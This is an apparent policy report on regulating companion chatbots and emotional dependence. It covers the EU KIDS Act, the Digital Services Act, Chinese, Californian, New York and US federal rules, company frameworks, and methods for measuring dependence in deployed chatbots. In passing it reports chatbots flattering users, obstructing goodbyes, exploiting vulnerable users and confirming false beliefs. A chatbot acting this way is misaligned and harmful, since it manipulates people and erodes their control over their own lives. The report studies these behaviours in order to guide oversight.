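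OpenAI will soon have further duties for ChatGPT under a different law, the Digital Services Act. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules* that OpenAI has four months to prepare to undergo annual independent audits and share internal data with approved researchers. Companies choose their own auditors, which weakens the audits somewhat.

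### Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act

In May 2026 the EU still had no legal framework specific to AI companions, according to Negreiro and Anaç (2026) of the European Parliament's research service. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September, would create one for minors. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes what Article 14 would require of companion apps and general chatbots that minors can use:

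- **Design:** companies must avoid simulating personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- **Memory:** by default, a chatbot must not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where this is necessary for safety.
- **Risk assessment:** companies must assess the risks before release and continue to monitor them afterwards.

A chatbot built into a social network, video platform or game also could not switch on automatically or appear prominently, and it would have to give minors an easy way to opt out. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, as Euractiv reports in *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

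Small companies would be exempt from monitoring after release, the part of Article 14 most likely to detect dependence. This is a notable gap because EU law generally counts a company as small if it has fewer than 50 employees and modest revenue, and a companion app can reach many users with a staff of that size.

The authorities that supervise the AI Act would enforce these duties (Galissaire, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, 2026). None of the duties applies yet. Public feedback closed on 26 November (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*, 2026), and the European Parliament and the member states' governments may still change the text.

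The European Commission and Parliament may disagree about age limits. The Commission would generally bar children under 13 from having social media accounts but let them use AI companions under parental controls. Parliament has called for a minimum age of 16 for both, with access from 13 if parents consent, according to its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. A report for the Commission, described in MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026), recommended supervision for under-13s and a requirement that companies prove their products are safe for minors.

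### Attachment, dependency and memory

Roeingh's main objection to Article 14 is that nobody knows when attachment becomes dependency. A child may return to the same companion every day and find it comforting without being harmed. A chatbot may seem like a friend just because it is consistently kind and agreeable, even if it never claims to be one. Training can produce this behaviour, but Article 14 does not expressly mention it.

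Regulators can ban clearly unacceptable designs without defining exactly where acceptable design ends. Roeingh's examples of the grey area include a companion that acts upset when a child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. A company can avoid all three and still offer a friendly chatbot. Chatbots that do nothing objectionable in any single reply are harder to regulate. A company would have to follow their users over time, and the law would need to specify what counts as evidence of dependency. The same design may also affect a ten-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, so one result for all minors would not be enough.

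The limit on memory is also controversial. The Commission's reason is that a chatbot with a long memory can accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. But Roeingh points out that memory can protect a child. If a teenager mentions suicidal thoughts one evening, a chatbot that has forgotten this by the next day may miss the significance of an ambiguous remark. The safety exception addresses this case, though the company would still have to store the conversation and decide which parts are necessary for safety.

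The trials that varied a chatbot's memory suggest that this rule would protect privacy more than it would reduce dependence. But they studied adults for at most four weeks, so a long memory might matter more for a child who uses a companion for a year.

### China's rules for humanlike chatbots

China's rules, issued in 2026, cover AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The requirements described here come from a draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published in December 2025, so details may differ in the final version.

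The draft prohibited companies from designing services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. It required them to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and barred them from obstructing people who wanted to leave an emotional companion. Companies also had to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and intervene when someone showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction. Minors needed a guardian's consent to use emotional companions. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users had to undergo a security assessment.

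These rules address individual control more directly than the European ones because they protect adults and don't require proof of significant harm. The rule against obstructing people who want to leave would cover many of the chatbot replies that De Freitas and colleagues found when simulated users said goodbye.

However, to detect dependence in this way, a company must continually analyse what people confide to their companions. This is a serious loss of privacy anywhere, and more so where the state can obtain the records and censors what chatbots may write. A ban on design goals is also easy to evade if regulators look only at stated intentions, because a company can select the chatbot version with the most return visits without writing down that it wants users to be addicted.

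### Companion laws in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 243 covers chatbots that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, but exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. The company must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human. It must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. When the company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. For these users, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

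New York's law applies to adults and children. Companies must have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also tell users at the start of a conversation that the companion is not human, and repeat this at least every three hours while it continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Neither law prohibits designs that make people dependent. An early version of the California bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which slot machines also use, but legislators removed that provision. The reminders are a weak substitute because a teenager who talks to a companion for two hours every night would never see one.

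California's governor also vetoed a stricter bill in October 2025. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. The governor objected that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on minors using these products. Any rule that demands proof of safety has this problem, because no company can show that a chatbot will never produce a harmful reply.

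### Federal bills and free speech

Members of Congress have proposed several federal laws, mostly to protect minors. The CHATBOT Act, introduced in April 2026, would require companies to provide parental controls. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* reports that a separate bill to restrict chatbots for children passed a Senate committee 22 to 0. The US Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require independent audits and ban advertising targeted at children.

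Two bills deal more directly with dependence. The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban features designed to create compulsive use when a company knows a user is under 18. The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and parents could enforce it, according to Congress.wiki's *Youth AI Privacy Act*. The text published by the US Congress also raises the concern that chatbots could weave advertising into their answers, where children would struggle to recognise it. The second bill, from two House Democrats, would require developers to regularly assess the risk that their products foster emotional dependence (Whitford, 2026).

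In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor their companion chatbots' effects on children. The commission can demand this information without accusing anyone of breaking the law, but an inquiry does not require a company to change its product.

Any American law on what chatbots may write could be challenged under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because states generally can't restrict speech just because they consider it bad for children. Companies can argue that a chatbot's replies deserve similar protection, or that users have a right to receive them. In the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, the judge declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output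 as protected speech, but no higher court has settled the question.

One response is to regulate features instead of content, as JCOTS, a Virginia legislative commission, recommends in its *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). Time limits, memory and notifications are clearly features, but the distinction is much less clear for relationship-seeking, because when a companion chatbot tells a child that it missed them, the feature consists of words. Rules on testing and disclosure to regulators would avoid much of this problem, since they don't prohibit any particular reply.

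### The case against copying social media rules

The most detailed case against many of these proposals is *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. Ambrose accepts that children need protection, but argues that legislators are applying ineffective ideas from social media, such as age verification, content restrictions and bans, to a very different product. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills by August 2026, so companies could also face conflicting rules in different states.

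This argument centers on privacy, because a chatbot that must check everyone's age has to collect more personal information, including from adults. Ambrose would instead have parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up. The device would then signal this to apps and websites, so they would not have to ask anyone for identification.

Article 14 of the KIDS Act takes nearly the opposite approach. Its duties apply unless the company has established that a user is over 18, so a company that doesn't check ages would have to give everyone the version designed for minors. Adults who wanted a companion with a memory would probably have to prove their age. The European Parliament wants age checks that preserve privacy, for example by confirming that someone is over 18 without revealing who they are. Even then, some adults may not want to prove their age before confiding in a chatbot.

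A device signal is less intrusive, but it works only if parents know they need it. In a survey of French families in June 2026, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds reported using general-purpose AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. Only 32% of parents felt sufficiently supported in guiding their children's use. Galissaire (2026) describes the survey in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* and argues from these results that companies should bear the main responsibility. Parents' limited awareness and support also weaken the case for the KIDS Act's reliance on parental controls for younger children.

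Ambrose also warns against the "addiction" narrative. The evidence partly supports this warning, but a law can address lost control without calling it addiction. In the French survey, 59% of teenagers who used AI companions felt they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general-purpose chatbots. That feeling is close to what losing individual control means, although it is not a diagnosis.

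Ambrose's advice to favour digital literacy over reliance on warning labels fits the experiments well, since a short lesson on how chatbots persuade worked better than an AI label. The advice not to "scapegoat sycophancy" is harder to accept. The trials of flattering chatbots justify requiring companies to test for sycophancy, though they don't show that it is to blame for the worst harms to children, because they found modest effects and involved adults.

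### Company rules on persuasion and reliance

The leading AI companies have their own safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. The three largest American developers treat persuasion differently.

| Company | Persuasion or manipulation in its safety framework |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | One of four tracked risks from 2023, removed in April 2025 |
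| Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation added in September 2025 |
| Anthropic | Left out of the October 2024 version as not yet well enough understood |

Under its original framework, OpenAI rated each model's persuasiveness from low to critical and could not release a model still rated high after safety measures. It rated GPT-4o medium. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI decided to handle persuasion through other means, including its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse, such as the Russian and Iranian influence campaigns it has reported on.

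Investigations can identify operators who misuse ChatGPT, but they can't catch an update that makes ChatGPT itself more persuasive, as happened between two versions of GPT-4o in the British experiments. The framework no longer limits a model's release for persuasiveness alone. However, OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which still commits it to assessing its most powerful models for harmful manipulation.

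Google DeepMind set a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm on a large scale. When a model approaches it, the company must consider extra safeguards. The threshold is hard to apply because the company's own researchers could not count manipulative tactics reliably. It is also so high that a chatbot could make many users a little more dependent without approaching it.

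Everyday reliance is mostly left to the companies' published behaviour rules. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The section says models should support users' connections with other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows forms of reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of help. The constitution also rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses people's reason.

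Anthropic's standard comes close to the definition of individual control, but a chatbot can only guess what a user would endorse on reflection. Claude has also sometimes fallen short, since some users regretted sending messages it drafted. Companies can choose to rewrite these documents. In *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots*, OpenAI calls for more targeted and consistent rules for young people across Europe that don't limit access to useful tools. These rules would do little for adults who rely too heavily on a chatbot, and for now their main protection is what the company has promised.

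## What oversight of deployment would have to measure and be able to change

A company's promise to discourage unhealthy reliance means little if nobody can check whether its users are becoming more reliant. Oversight of a deployed chatbot requires four abilities:

1. Detecting an effect on users.
2. Attributing the effect to a particular design or model.
3. Deciding whether the effect is acceptable.
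4. Changing or withdrawing the system.

Companies have the data and live tests they need to measure how dependent their users are and whether an update made them more so, but none appears to have published a long test of this. No law defines how much dependence is too much. Companies can change the chatbots they run, though attached users may resist. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

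### Why tests before release miss slow harms

Before releasing a model, a company can ask it difficult questions, have other AI models play the part of users, and test it with a small group of people for a few days. These tests can catch bad replies, but not a harm that takes six months to develop, such as users losing touch with their friends. Simulated users have no friends, and a trial of a few days is usually too short to show real users losing touch with theirs.

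Online platforms have a similar problem predicting their own business results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most industry tests last two weeks or less, and they usually get the direction of an effect right. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of experiments.

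The exceptions often involve the quality of what people see. Facebook once removed some of the quality checks from its ranking system, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. Flattery from a chatbot might also increase activity at first and reduce it later, since people may like it immediately but tire of it. But if flattery made people dependent, their activity might never fall, so a company would have to measure more than activity.

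Averages can also hide harm to the worst-affected users. Suppose an update lowers the well-being of 2% of users by half a standard deviation and raises everyone else's by 0.02 standard deviations. The company would see a slight improvement, because the average rises by about 0.01 standard deviations. The simulated chatbot that exploited only the vulnerable 2% could have produced a result like this. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research centre, proposes in *Better Feeds* that social media platforms measure and publish harms to at-risk groups. But researchers can't always tell in advance who is at risk, so counting serious cases also helps.

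Approval ratings are a poor substitute for measuring outcomes, because users give them before they know how things will turn out, and some never find out. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which users had acted on false beliefs, and most of those users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret.

### How large a trial would have to be

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. Attachment is not the same as dependence, but the figure gives a rough idea of the scale of the problem. If 0.15% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were seriously dependent, an update that raised the share to 0.20% would add 600,000 people.

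To detect the rise, a company could give one group the update and leave another on the old version. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if the update makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With *p*₁ = 0.0015 and *p*₂ = 0.0020, *n* is about 110,000.

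Groups of this size would contain about 165 and 220 dependent people. Chance typically shifts the difference between two such counts by about 20, so it would be unlikely to produce a gap of 55. With 2,000 people in each group, we would expect three cases in one and four in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A trial that small could reliably detect an increase only if the rate rose to about 0.7%, almost five times the original rate.

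The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that much of the evidence on chatbot use comes from short studies or company disclosures, and suggests that the US Congress could fund longer studies. These would help measure common effects, such as a small change in loneliness, but measuring rare effects requires many more participants. Few universities could randomly assign 220,000 people to two versions of a chatbot and follow them for a year, whereas for OpenAI this would involve less than 0.02% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

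The trial would need to be larger if the company couldn't identify dependent users reliably. If its method found 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, the trial would need about 200,000 people per group. A companion app where dependence was more common could run a much smaller trial, since detecting a rise from 5% to 7% takes only about 2,200 people per group. Small companies could therefore do useful monitoring after release, although the proposed KIDS Act would exempt them from it.

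### Holding back a change from some users

A company can run a randomised trial of an update by keeping a holdout group, a small random share of users who stay on the old version when everyone else gets the new one. Without a holdout group, a company may see a problem grow and not know why, as with the rise in disempowerment potential that Sharma and colleagues found in rated conversations with Claude. The rise also occurred within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal conversations could not fully explain it. It was gradual, which suggests that new models were not the only cause.

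The Knight-Georgetown Institute would require social media platforms to continuously run holdouts lasting at least 12 months, publish the combined results and have an independent body audit them. The same rule could apply to chatbots, but they change a lot in a year. If a company updates the main version ten times while the holdout group keeps the old one, the comparison shows only the combined effect of the updates. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Companies could use a long holdout to detect that something has gone wrong, and separate holdouts to test the changes that cause most concern, such as a warmer personality.

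Holdouts are expensive because engineers must maintain an old version. The people using that version also miss any improvements, and it can't stay completely unchanged because a company shouldn't withhold an urgent safety fix. Paying 220,000 people $5 each to answer a survey would add $1.1 million, which a large company could afford but a start-up might not.

Sigerson and colleagues explain that even a few long holdouts can show whether a quicker measurement predicts the long-term result, so companies would not need one for every update. If users who say after two weeks that they stayed up too late tend to be dependent a year later, the company could check that answer first. But a quick measurement can stop predicting the long-term result once staff try to improve the number. For example, a platform that judges updates by activity on the seventh day can raise it by sending everyone a notification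 that day, without making people more likely to stay.

### What users endorse later, and what their messages reveal

To measure individual control, a company could ask randomly chosen users several months later whether they are glad of the time they spent with the chatbot, whether they have tried and failed to cut down, and whether they regret acting on its advice. Users would judge by their own standards. The questions would work poorly for people who still hold a false belief they adopted, so the company should also ask about things like sleep and time with friends.

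People who are badly affected may not answer surveys, but their messages may show signs of trouble. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, listed 35 kinds of harm and 14 behaviours that could indicate emotional over-reliance. They looked for both in 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, leaving out purely role-play histories. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, and harm in 10.5%.

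The most common behaviours counted in the 63.2% were telling the chatbot about one's private life and treating it as a real companion, and one person was counted for asking about its "life as a spy". The figure is therefore not a rate of dependence. Just five histories contained 60.7% of the flagged messages.

The researchers then tested whether three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could find these behaviours. At least one setup met their standard for 12 of the 14. The models missed every instance of the other two, in which users said they no longer needed to talk to other people or returned to the chatbot compulsively. These two are the closest to dependence, but the first appeared only five times and the second once, so the study provides little evidence on whether models could learn to detect them.

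The results also don't show how accurate the detectors would be in ordinary use. In the test, one message in five contained the behaviour the detector was looking for. In the donated chats, users claimed that the chatbot was uniquely able to meet their needs in only about one message in 800. Suppose a detector finds 90% of such claims and wrongly flags 5% of other messages. Its alarms would be correct 82% of the time in the test, but only about 2% of the time in the donated chats. The rate of false alarms might be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many confusing messages in the test.

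A detector with so many false alarms should not be used to decide whom to warn or restrict. It could still be used to compare a holdout group with users who received the update, because false alarms should be about equally common in both groups. The comparison would fail if the update changed how people write. For example, a warmer chatbot might draw affectionate messages from people who aren't dependent.

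Scanning private conversations is intrusive even if no employee reads them. To limit the intrusion, Nguyen and colleagues ran the models locally and sent none of the chats to outside AI companies. But protecting privacy also makes dependence harder to detect. Privacy protections kept Sharma and colleagues from linking conversations by the same user. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, so they could study trends only in rated ones. A panel of users who agreed to let researchers link their conversations over a year would be a reasonable compromise, although volunteers may differ from other users.

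Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for. Data & Society, an American research institute, recommends in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* that companies give users a clear way to report harmful replies, answer within set deadlines and have people review the most serious complaints. Relatives should probably be able to report too, since someone with a delusion is unlikely to complain about the chatbot that confirms it. Reports can't show how common a harm is, but a cluster of them after an update is a reason to investigate. Each report would need to record the chatbot's version.

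### Access that companies cannot withdraw

Companies have commercial reasons to play down bad results, so outsiders need to see those results too. Their access should not depend on a company's goodwill, because social media companies have cut off researchers before. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, recalls that in 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising. In 2023 Twitter ended free data access for academics and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to monitor Facebook and Instagram.

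Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, considers chatbots harder to audit than social media. Outsiders can collect public posts, but only the user and the company can see a private chat.

Researchers have found some ways around this. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people obtained their ChatGPT data under EU data protection law and donated it. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) tracks Reddit posts around model and product releases. Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feeds on X with a browser extension that didn't need the company's permission, and a similar tool could filter a chatbot's replies for a random group of users. These methods are too small or indirect to measure rare harms. If 0.15% of users were seriously dependent, a random sample of 300 would probably include none of them.

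The EU's Digital Services Act offers a better legal model, because it gives approved researchers a right to data for studying risks to society. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out how this works. Researchers can request the results of A/B tests, which are live comparisons of versions of a product. To protect users, the authorities can require researchers to analyse the data in a secure environment. Commercial concerns can justify stricter security but do not automatically justify refusing a request.

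These rules will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027, though it is unclear how far they cover ordinary chat. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that the rules clearly cover ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* lists negative effects on users' physical and mental well-being among those risks.

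Researchers also have to specify the data they want, which is difficult when they don't know what a company holds. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* calls this a "data standoff". Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but these need not be complete.

A right of access is also of little use if a company has never run a long holdout or asked its users about dependence, because it has no results to hand over. Lawmakers would therefore need to combine the right with a duty to run these studies.

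### Deciding how much dependence is acceptable

Belli compares chatbots with food. EU law defines what safe food is, and national authorities test samples. For AI, both the EU's AI Act and California's main AI safety law, SB 53, rely mostly on companies' own assessments. Each company chooses the method and defines which behaviour counts as harmful.

A safe level of dependence is harder to define than a safe level of a contaminant, because the same relationship can both help and harm a person. One participant in the study by Nguyen and colleagues told a companion chatbot that it had helped keep them alive, but also felt guilty for not making more time for it.

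Tappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that whether a chatbot harms or benefits someone also depends on what it replaces. An hour a night with a companion chatbot may be a loss for someone who would otherwise see friends and a gain for someone who would otherwise drink alone. A holdout compares a new version with an old one, so it can't show what people's lives would be like without either. Researchers would need deactivation experiments for that.

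Companies and regulators could at least agree on a limit before they see the results. For example, a company might commit to reversing any update that raises serious dependence by a third, the increase used in the sample-size example. Without such a commitment, a company with rising sales could easily justify dismissing a bad result. The rules may also be wrong. JCOTS recommends that legislators review the effects of chatbot laws after passing them.

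Critics may see any such limit as paternalistic. Ambrose, for instance, advises policymakers against regulating time limits even for children's chatbots. But measuring dependence doesn't stop anyone from using a chatbot, and asking people what they later endorse leaves much of the judgement to them. Sharma and colleagues likewise don't treat deferring to a chatbot as harmful in itself.

The hardest case is an adult who depends on a chatbot, knows it and doesn't want to change. There is little justification for taking this person's companion away, but there may still be a good case for stopping the company from making new users equally dependent.

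### Correcting a chatbot that people are attached to

A company can quickly change a chatbot that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI showed when it reversed an update that made GPT-4o flatter users within days of releasing it. But few rules let regulators order a change just because a design makes adults dependent. Even a regulator with that power could face strong opposition from the people it was trying to protect.

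As with the protests over GPT-4o, it may be hard to tell whether these users are dependent, but their distress is real either way. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on users of Soulmate, a companion app, who described its closure as losing a relationship. Some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Companies will also hear more readily from these users than from people the current version might harm in future, who don't yet know they have a reason to complain.

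A chatbot is easiest to correct before most people have the new version, so a company could first release that version to a small random group and wait before releasing it more widely. Once many users are attached, the company could give them notice before changing the harmful behaviour, and keep the companion's name and memories. It could also test the correction on a random group of users, measuring their distress in the first weeks and their well-being several months later.

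If the distress faded and people were glad about the change, the company would have good reason to go ahead despite protests. If the distress persisted, the company could keep the old version for existing users and stop offering it to new ones. Some people would remain dependent, but their number would no longer grow.

Some corrections may hardly bother anyone. OpenAI tested safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that develop over time, and found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without them. Changing a companion's personality would be much more noticeable, and doing it secretly would give users good reason to distrust the company.

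### Models that no company can recall

Withdrawal does not work for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network for anyone to download. The developer can remove the original file but not the copies. Someone who runs a copy at home can change its instructions or retrain it, and auditors have no data on how they use it.

Many people use open models through an app that somebody else runs. Chai, for example, built its companion app on an open model but could still have changed or closed the service. Regulators can therefore apply the same duties to whoever deploys a model, whether or not they made it. If a service ignores those duties, app stores, hosting companies and payment providers could stop working with it. These measures would not reach people who run a model privately, or a covert operator who uses one to influence others.

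Developers of open models need to find problems before publication, when tests are least able to detect slow harms. They could offer a new model only through their own service for several months, compare its users with a holdout group, and publish the model if no serious problems appeared. The delay would also hinder researchers. Nguyen and colleagues used open models to analyse intimate chats privately, and the trial that varied a chatbot's friendliness by degrees required adjusting an open model's internals.
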